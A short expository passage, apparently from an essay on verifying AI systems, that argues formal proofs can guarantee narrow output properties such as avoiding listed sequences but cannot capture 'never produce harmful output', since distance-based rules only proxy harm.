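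Easily produced proofs help with narrow properties such as "never produce a sequence on this list", which is an ordinary postcondition that a program can meet exactly. "Never produce a harmful sequence" lacks a formal definition, as does "recognise every cat". A designer could extend the list to all sequences within some distance of a listed one, but that distance would be a proxy for harm, as pixel distance is for appearance. Some harmless sequences would fall within the distance and some dangerous ones outside it, and a proof that the machine follows the rule would not show how many.
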